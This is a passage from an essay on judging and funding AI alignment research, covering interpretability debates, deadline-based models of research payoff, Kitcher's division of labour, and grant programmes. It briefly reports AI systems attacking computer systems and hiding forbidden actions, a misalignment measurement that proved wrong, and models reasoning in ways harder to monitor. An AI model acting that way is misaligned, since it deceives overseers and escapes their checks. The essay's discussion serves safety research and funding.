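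These results weaken one reason for abandoning the ambitious goal, but they don't achieve it. Random text is an easy comparison, and a good label for every neuron falls far short of explaining how billions of weights produce a lie. Cammarata and the others work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, so the ambitious approach can still attract money.

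Each side can cite this episode. If Cammarata is right, DeepMind gave up on reverse-engineering less than a year before the approach became more promising. But much of the field had also spent years on a detour because a few striking examples convinced researchers of a theory, which is what advocates of early tests warn about. Tigges and colleagues made their case with predictions that could have failed, a kind of proxy task that Nanda and colleagues recommend.

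### Fields form around solved problems

Franklin won over rival electricians by explaining the Leyden jar, which all of them wanted to understand. Some alignment researchers draw the lesson that their field will settle on a shared approach when somebody solves a problem that the competing groups all recognise. A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a LessWrong post by Raymond Arnold, argues that people with different basic concepts rarely agree about what a thing is, but they can agree that it doesn't work. When somebody makes it work, the others have to concede something, whatever they thought of that person's ideas.

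The same commenter offers an exception. Sometimes the problem everyone recognises is their own confusion, and a new idea clears it up for all of them at once, as Church's and Turing's definitions of computation did. People in agent foundations hope to do the same for agency. The commenter thinks such cases are uncommon, because people start from very different concepts.

The commenter therefore thinks individual scientists should ask whether an idea brings them closer to understanding what is happening, and expects outsiders to look at whether problems are getting solved. This division seems fair. It also suggests that theorists who want outside money should find out which problems other groups consider important, because a result that impresses only people who already share a frame will not do what Franklin's result did.

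### Time is short

Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they care most about the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Short timelines make their case for quick feedback more urgent, but they would still want it if AGI were twenty years away, because they think long projects generally break down into shorter steps that people can check.

Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the same direction a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science. Near-term research is needed to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

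Models have also become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues had called reading a model's reasoning "remarkably convenient and powerful". A method that passes every test on today's models can therefore lose much of its value on the next ones.

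The two teams are not independent sources of support for judging research by its uses. Lindsey's work on Sonnet was DeepMind's main example, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the post. Both teams also work for companies that have to check their own models before releasing them. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and they may well be right. But a charity that funds theorists has no models to release, and it has less reason to pay for research with an 18-month horizon if the companies already do.

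### Most progress comes in small steps

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, complained in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that large parts of AI safety no longer try to solve alignment. Ngo called this attitude "marginalist" and said everyone seemed to have given up. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements, and that many people simply think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk. Shah listed several methods that might make the difference between catastrophe and safety, including monitoring what models write as they reason.

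Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because it combined two different complaints. One is about work that mainly aims to persuade politicians and company leaders. The other is about engineering that tries to make models safer without explaining anything fundamental about intelligence. Ngo thinks such engineering reduces the risk of everyone dying only if people get lucky, and that it can also do harm. But Ngo doesn't think a deep understanding of intelligence is necessary for humanity to survive. Within AI safety, only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability seem robustly good to Ngo.

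Shah thought this was hard to combine with Ngo's view that the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. Suppose the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve,

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

where *x* stands for everything that affects the outcome, including people's efforts. If *p* is 50%, adding 0.2 to *x* raises it to 55%. If *p* is 5%, the same addition raises it only to 6%. Someone who thinks the odds are middling should therefore expect many small improvements to be worth making. Shah allowed for exceptions, for example if people have almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements.

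That exception seems close to what Ngo believes, since Ngo is unsure whether most engineering work does good, does harm or makes no difference. If so, Ngo and Shah disagree more about whether anyone can recognise progress than about how it happens. Shah's view fits the past better, because engineers in most fields have improved things for long periods without deep theory. But those engineers could usually see whether their work had succeeded, such as whether a bridge stood up, whereas alignment researchers measured a 0% rate of misalignment in Sonnet 4.5 and then had to discover that the figure was wrong.

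### The largest payoffs are hard to foresee

Ngo first objected that the DeepMind post asks researchers for a theory of change, an account of how their work will lead to the result they want. Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before working out their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo argues that people who reason this way will steer away from the most important discoveries.

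The Newton example gives Ngo a good argument against demanding a theory of change, but a much weaker one against demanding a test. Newton could not have explained in 1687 how mechanics would benefit anyone three centuries later, so he would have lacked the North Star that the DeepMind method requires. But he could have passed a proxy task, because his laws predicted Kepler's elliptical orbits. Curiosity is also an unreliable guide by itself, since it led Newton into alchemy as well.

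Nanda and colleagues think undirected research might well produce the most important insights, and they want part of the field to do it, though they disagree about how much. But they argue that researchers already do more of it than is worthwhile, because they enjoy it. They say it is harder to know which ideas are great than to stick with a great one.

Dmitry Vaintrob defends undirected research on different grounds. People understand much more about AI than they did a few years ago, but nobody knows what they will understand next or how governments and companies will use it. Vaintrob therefore thinks it is a mistake to plan how today's project will lead to a safe world, and that researchers should build better models of the subject instead. This is reasonable advice for a whole field, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two projects that are both meant to produce better models.

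Another commenter on the DeepMind post objected that curiosity may also have been the main driver of AI progress, and so of the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took over when the field set this aside to pursue measurable targets. Ngo admits that it is easy to tell such a story in hindsight.

Interpretability research gives the objection some force. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford defends the field by listing cases where it led to better AI. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the best then available. Later, the discovery of a mechanism that language models use to continue patterns helped people design better models of another kind. Potts counts these as successes, and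 for most purposes they are, but a funder worried about how fast AI is advancing may see them as harmful, and as a reason to doubt that research into how networks work is robustly good.

### Good research leads to better research

In *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, Arnold recalls asking Wentworth how many paradigms away the right one for alignment was. Wentworth guessed about three, and expected work on natural abstractions to lead to a paradigm closer to the right one. On this view, a funder should consider what a line of research is likely to lead to, as well as what it can do now.

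Arnold contrasts this with AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned. Arnold half remembers a debate in which Wentworth argued that control is manageable but unlikely to lead to better paradigms, while Ryan Greenblatt defended it as a real help with aligning much more capable systems. Greenblatt does not recall the exchange, and says the more immediate aim is to get a huge amount of useful work out of AI systems, which might then help with alignment. If that works, control could still lead to better theories, because AI systems would help find them.

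Arnold wonders whether anyone can answer the question accurately, and the history of science gives reason for doubt. Failed reframings can also lead to new research, as the vortex theory of the atom did in knot theory. In 1880 a supporter could have correctly said that the theory would open up new lines of research. Wentworth's estimate of three paradigms is also hard to check, because he gives no dates and doesn't describe what the first step would look like.

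Another comment on Arnold's post suggests a more practical test, which is whether the value of a line of research depends on its being right about many things or comes largely from finding out where it is wrong. Tycho's observations would have been valuable whether or not the Earth moved, while much of the mathematics of vortex atoms was valuable only if atoms were vortices. By this test, trying to find natural latents in real networks looks better than improving the theorem again, because people would learn from a clear failure that the concepts they care about may need a different treatment.

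### Hard problems need a central insight

In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) proposed a filter that theorists could apply to their own work. Ngo observed that solving hard scientific problems "usually requires compelling insights", and asked people who propose alignment techniques to name the idea that is surprising or new enough to succeed even if alignment turns out to be difficult.

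This demand is compatible with Ngo's later complaint about theories of change, since Darwin could have named natural selection as his central idea without knowing how anyone would use it. A funder can also make the demand before there are any results.

Adam Shimi, who also studies how alignment research makes progress, replied that the filter is too strict. Shimi predicted that most great scientific solutions depended on an earlier step that looked wrong or confused at the time, and that a funder who applied the filter then would have stopped the work. Shimi also accused Ngo of a double standard for judging Einstein and Darwin by their finished theories but Turing by an unfinished one. Another of Shimi's examples is Galileo, who made sense of a moving Earth partly by changing what people meant by rest and motion, which must have looked to opponents like changing the rules.

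Ngo liked the objection and narrowed the claim. Ngo's main aim was to distinguish people who think they have an insight big enough to solve alignment from people who have made little headway and are following the best direction they can find. Newcomers often can't tell these groups apart, and waste a lot of time as a result. Ngo denied that there was a double standard, because Darwin's insight also needed decades of work before it became a mature theory. A third commenter thought a compelling explanation is something to look for after a breakthrough, but a poor way to choose what to work on.

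Shimi seems to be right about how discoveries happen, since Kepler reached the ellipse by working through a circular orbit that failed. But Ngo's narrower request is still reasonable despite the objection, because a researcher can honestly describe an idea as a useful mistake. A funder would probably, and rightly, pay less for such an idea than for a claimed solution.

Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, rejects the premise. He argues that alignment is engineering, since it tries to make something rather than understand something that already exists. Engineers usually solve hard problems by improving and combining many components. That is how they got into space and went from vacuum tubes to microscopic circuits, without any special insight. It would therefore be a mistake to ask which part solved the hard problem.

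Both of Drexler's examples relied on existing science. Rocket engineers had Newton's mechanics, and the inventors of the transistor had quantum mechanics, so they could reliably predict what their components would do. If alignment researchers have a similar theory for neural networks, Drexler's comparison is strong. If they don't, engineers may first need theorists to develop one.

Nathan Helm-Burger suggested that the two kinds of work can help each other, since engineering can clarify the problem and supply better tools for gathering data, which makes profound insights easier to find. He added that when no clear theory exists and more data is available, scientists should collect it. Ngo agreed completely and promised to add the point to the post.

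### What evidence would change people's minds?

Nanda and colleagues have more or less said that they would judge reverse-engineering as they judge everything else, by what it achieves on tasks. Goodfire could make a strong case to them by using descriptions of neurons to find a hidden goal in a model after simpler methods had failed. Theorists could do so by using the learning coefficient to identify a new ability before ordinary tests detected it, or by using the theorem on natural latents to predict correctly which concepts two networks would share.

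For Ngo, one sign of scientific work is that people know in advance whether it will succeed. Engineers could weaken that case by correctly predicting in writing, several times in a row and without deep theory, where their methods will fail on the next generation of models. Wentworth's position would lose support if work on natural abstractions went on for years without producing a better frame, but only if Wentworth had first said how many years would be too many.

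The evidence most likely to persuade both theorists and engineers is how well a method carries over from one generation of models to the next. Results on current models alone are unlikely to persuade theorists who worry about later ones, and engineers won't be persuaded by a theorem nobody can test. Researchers could start by trying the subtraction that exposed Sonnet 4.5 on models that reason mostly without writing anything down. If it still works, that would favour the engineers. If it fails, and a theorist had explained beforehand why it would, that would be a good reason to fund the theorist.

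## How to fund theory when time may be short

A funder who must decide this year can't wait to see how well each method carries over to the next generation of models. The value of pursuing a theory is usually calculated as the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost, which ignores when the result arrives. Timing hardly matters for knot theory, but a result about alignment may be worth little if it arrives after companies have built the systems it concerns.

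### A model with a deadline

Suppose a payoff counts only if it arrives before some deadline. Leaving costs aside, the expected value of a line of research is then

*V* = *q* × *P*(*T* ≤ *D*) × *B*

where *q* is the chance that the frame is right, *T* is the time from now until the payoff, *D* is the time until the deadline, and *B* is the size of the payoff. The simplest assumption about *T* is that a payoff that has not yet arrived is equally likely to arrive in any coming year. If the mean lag is *m* years, the chance that the payoff arrives in time is

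*P*(*T* ≤ *D*) = 1 − e^(−*D*/*m*)

The table compares slow work (mean lag of 30 years) with fast work (mean lag of 2 years). The last column shows how many times larger the slow work's *q* × *B* must be for it to be as good a bet as the fast work.

| Deadline | Slow work arrives in time | Fast work arrives in time | Slow work must be better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15% | 92% | 6.0 times |
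| 10 years | 28% | 99% | 3.5 times |
| 20 years | 49% | nearly 100% | 2.1 times |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the mean lag of alignment theory, and the measured lags in other fields depend heavily on who measured them. But the table shows that a short deadline alone doesn't rule out slow work. With five years left, a funder who thinks a theory would be ten times as valuable as a quick engineering result, and just as likely to be right, should still prefer the theory.

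Most funders are also unsure about the deadline. If 5 years and 20 years seem equally likely, slow work has a 32% chance of arriving in time and fast work has a 96% chance, so slow work has to be about three times as valuable to justify the same funding.

The assumption about *T* favors slow work, because it makes a payoff next year as likely as a payoff in any later year. But many frames needed a complement before they could pay off. Suppose the 30-year average consists of 15 years for someone to supply the complement and another 15 for someone to use it. The chance of a payoff within five years then falls from 15% to about 4.5%. If the fast work also has two steps, averaging one year each, the slow work has to be more than 20 times better. So a funder should find out whether the complement already exists before guessing a mean lag.

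### What AI does to the lag

If AI cut the mean lag of slow work from 30 years to 3, the chance of a payoff within five years would rise from 15% to 81%. The slow work would then need to be only about 13% better than the fast work. But the chance depends only on the ratio of the time left, *D*, to the mean lag, *m*, so if AI halves both, the chance stays the same.

AI has made it faster to prove stated conjectures. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved a famous open problem in 88 hours by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. That is about 100 years of work for a single agent, so the proof was quick but may have been expensive. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of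 the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), so AI models can do more than confirm what experts already believe.

Mathematicians had stated both problems precisely and agreed that they mattered long before AI solved them. Few problems in alignment theory are in that position, because theorists still disagree about how to define basic terms such as "agent".

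There is less evidence on whether AI can choose good definitions and questions. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested something close to this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months. But people had already decided what counted as success in these tasks. Choosing a definition of agency is harder to score, because the choice partly determines what success would be.

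Suppose proofs take 10 of the 30 years and finding the right concepts and complements takes the other 20. If AI made the proofs instantaneous and did nothing else, the mean lag would fall to 20 years, and the chance of a payoff within five years would rise only from 15% to 22%. Reaching 81% would require AI to speed up the rest of the work too.

A funder who expects AI to shorten the lag soon might save the money and wait. Suppose the mean lag is 30 years now but will drop to 3 in two years' time, and the deadline is five years away. Work that starts today has a 66% chance of paying off in time, and work that starts in two years has a 63% chance, so two years of human research add very little. But this assumes that AI systems will need no groundwork from people. If they will, the best things to fund now are probably candidate definitions, tests that could rule some of them out, and researchers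 who know the subject well enough to judge what the AI systems produce.

### Why a community should back several frames

Even if one frame looks best, it can be a mistake for everyone to work on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that the photographs are more likely to work. They therefore all choose the photographs, and they have still not found the structure.

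In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and *k* is how quickly extra people improve the odds. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods will succeed. If there are *N* people in all, the best number to put on the first method is

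*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*

Suppose there are 20 researchers, *k* is 0.1, and *p* is 50% for one method and 20% for the other. The chance that somebody succeeds is highest, at 46.7%, when 15 people work on the better method and 5 on the other. If all 20 work on the better method, the chance falls to 43.2%, because the twentieth person there adds only 0.7 percentage points, while the first person on the worse method would add 1.9.

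If there are only ten researchers, all of them should work on the better method. Alignment theory is a small field, so its funders have less reason to spread researchers across methods than a national physics agency does. How much less depends on *k*, which nobody knows.

Kitcher also considers two rival theories, one of which is true. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances that each is true. If everyone works on the true theory from the start, the community gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one it loses the same amount. If people split up and later find out which theory is right, they gain a smaller amount, *u*₂. With enough people on both theories, splitting up is better when

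*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁

where *p* is now the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems. If the odds are 55 to 45 and *p* is 50%, the community should split up unless *u*₁ is more than five times *u*₂. The exceptions, as Kitcher notes, are when *p* is low or immediate action is very valuable. A short deadline can produce both, since a true theory has less time to overcome its problems and people who learn late which theory is right have less time to use it. So the case for backing several frames gets weaker as the deadline approaches, even if funders are no surer which frame is best.

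Kitcher shows that ambition can help researchers divide the work sensibly without direction from funders, because someone who wants a prize may prefer a method that is less likely to work but has fewer competitors. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a related case for giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that this custom works especially well when a second success would add little to the first.

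But ambition would not work in the example with 20 researchers. If all 20 use the better method and are equally likely to win the prize, each has a 2.2% chance. Anyone who switched alone to the other method would have a 1.9% chance, so nobody would switch. Kitcher's result depends on methods whose chance of success rises quickly as people join. For methods that need a critical mass, Kitcher suggests that a whole laboratory may have to move at once.

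These models also assume that scientists know what everyone else is doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) dropped that assumption in a simulation of 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project. When the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, enough chose the harder project. When they could see only about a third of their colleagues, most chose the easier one, and when they could see fewer than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one.

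Funders are well placed to fix both problems. They can see who has applied to do what, publish that information, and pay a group to work on a neglected frame.

### Staged grants, long grants, lotteries and prizes

A staged grant pays for a short first phase and continues only if the work meets conditions that the funder and researcher agreed on in advance. Suppose a frame has a 10% chance of being right, would be worth 40 if it is, and costs 5 to develop fully. Funding it all at once has an expected value of 0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1. But if the first phase costs 1 and ends with a test that 80% of right frames and 20% of wrong ones pass, the expected gain is 3.2 and the expected cost is about 2, so the frame is worth funding in stages.

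This depends entirely on right frames being more likely than wrong ones to pass the test. If both have a 20% chance, the expected value is −1 again. A staged grant therefore suits work whose early results help predict its later ones. Most milestones, such as a published paper or a working prototype, favour the affordance-first criterion. A funder who puts understanding first could instead ask whether anyone has tried and failed to find counterexamples to a proposed definition.

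Long grants to people have the best evidence behind them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 biologists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 similarly accomplished scientists. The institute tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction, while the comparison group mostly relied on shorter government grants with more closely defined goals. The Hughes scientists went on to produce 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also produced about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they took more risks.

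The institute also pays generously, so freedom may not explain the whole difference. It chose people who had already succeeded in a field with clear standards, and few alignment theorists have such a record. Its appointments lasted five years and were often renewed, but a funder who expects a five-year deadline would have time for only one appointment.

*The Paradox of Progress* (Aishwarya, 2025) argues for funding talented people even when outcomes are unclear. Its examples include Katalin Karikó, whose university demoted her in 1995 after funders repeatedly rejected her work on mRNA, which later led to COVID-19 vaccines. Such examples have survivorship bias. Aishwarya suggests that funders study the breakthroughs they turned down, but they would need to study their other rejections too to avoid the same bias.

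Lotteries are useful when reviewers can reject bad proposals but cannot rank the good ones. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded small grants by drawing lots among applications that meet its standard. A lottery also protects unfashionable frames. If 10 of 100 sound proposals use a frame that most reviewers dislike, a panel choosing 30 might reject all ten, while a random draw would reject them all only about 2% of the time. Aishwarya describes a less drastic option that the US National Science Foundation is trying, a "golden ticket" that lets one very enthusiastic reviewer outweigh the others' low ratings. Neither method favours affordances or understanding, except through the standard that proposals must first meet.

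Prizes pay only for success, so they appeal to a funder who doesn't know whom to back. They need a target that can be described in advance, so they suit the affordance-first criterion. Prizes for theorems have become more practical because AI models can attempt the proofs and a proof checker such as Lean can verify them. But nobody can write the rules for a prize for the right definition of agency without already knowing roughly what that definition is. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), which compares grants with prizes, patents and contracts, concludes that grants are probably the best way to support early, exploratory science.

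A funder could combine these methods by offering prizes for conjectures that are already precise and giving a few theorists long grants to work on definitions. The long grants are riskier, so saying beforehand what would count as failure matters most for them.

### Who funds alignment theory now?

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs one of the largest programmes funding alignment research. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen of the applications. The funding totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and included £5.6 million from OpenAI.

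Applications to UK AISI's Alignment Project have to pass five tests: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's capacity to deliver. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines actionable research as having "clear, tangible outputs" and a route to being useful. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute pays them monthly in arrears once researchers have reported on their milestones.

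UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term effects. But it recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, and says that proposals with clear relevance, feasibility and "practical impact" are among the most likely to be shortlisted. If a project cannot be completed, funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

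These rules favour affordances in a fairly broad sense, since they accept a research paper as an output and a theorem can therefore qualify. In the model above, work with a mean lag of 30 years has only about a 6% chance of paying off during a two-year grant. A theorist with such a project has to promise something smaller along the way, which is easy with a list of conjectures but difficult for someone still looking for the right concepts.

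The selected projects include some serious theory. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the mathematics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, including what they should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, engineers could predict which of many possible solutions a network will settle on. Singular learning theory has so far explained this only for idealised learners. The project includes testing whether the method works at scale, so it would do well under either criterion.

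UK AISI has also tried to spread researchers across frames. When it launched the programme, it wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". The institute is also worried about time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as saying that alignment research was "not happening fast enough".

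Theorists cannot count on this money continuing. UK AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. By August it had closed applications. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest charitable funder of this kind of work in 2025. The publication Transformer, which it also funds, counted about $12 million in grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals mostly sought experiments on existing AI models, so it too leaned towards affordances.

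The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to set up Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University is a clearer example of paying for understanding. The laboratory studies the foundations of decision theory and game theory for machines that need to cooperate, a subject close to the work on programs that read each other's source code. The foundation gave $500,000 over 2021 to 2025. The grant lasted more than twice as long as the longest projects UK AISI recommends, but came to only about $100,000 a year.

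The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, put understanding first for many years. Its researchers developed logical induction and much of the work on embedded agency. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year, and some members continued the work elsewhere.

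MIRI gave the deadline as its reason for stopping, so its decision is weak evidence that the frames were wrong. It also made that decision more than two years before AI models began solving famous open problems. A funder who accepted MIRI's reasoning in 2024 should now ask how much of the remaining work consists of proofs. If most of it is still a search for the right concepts, MIRI's reason for stopping is nearly as strong as it was then.
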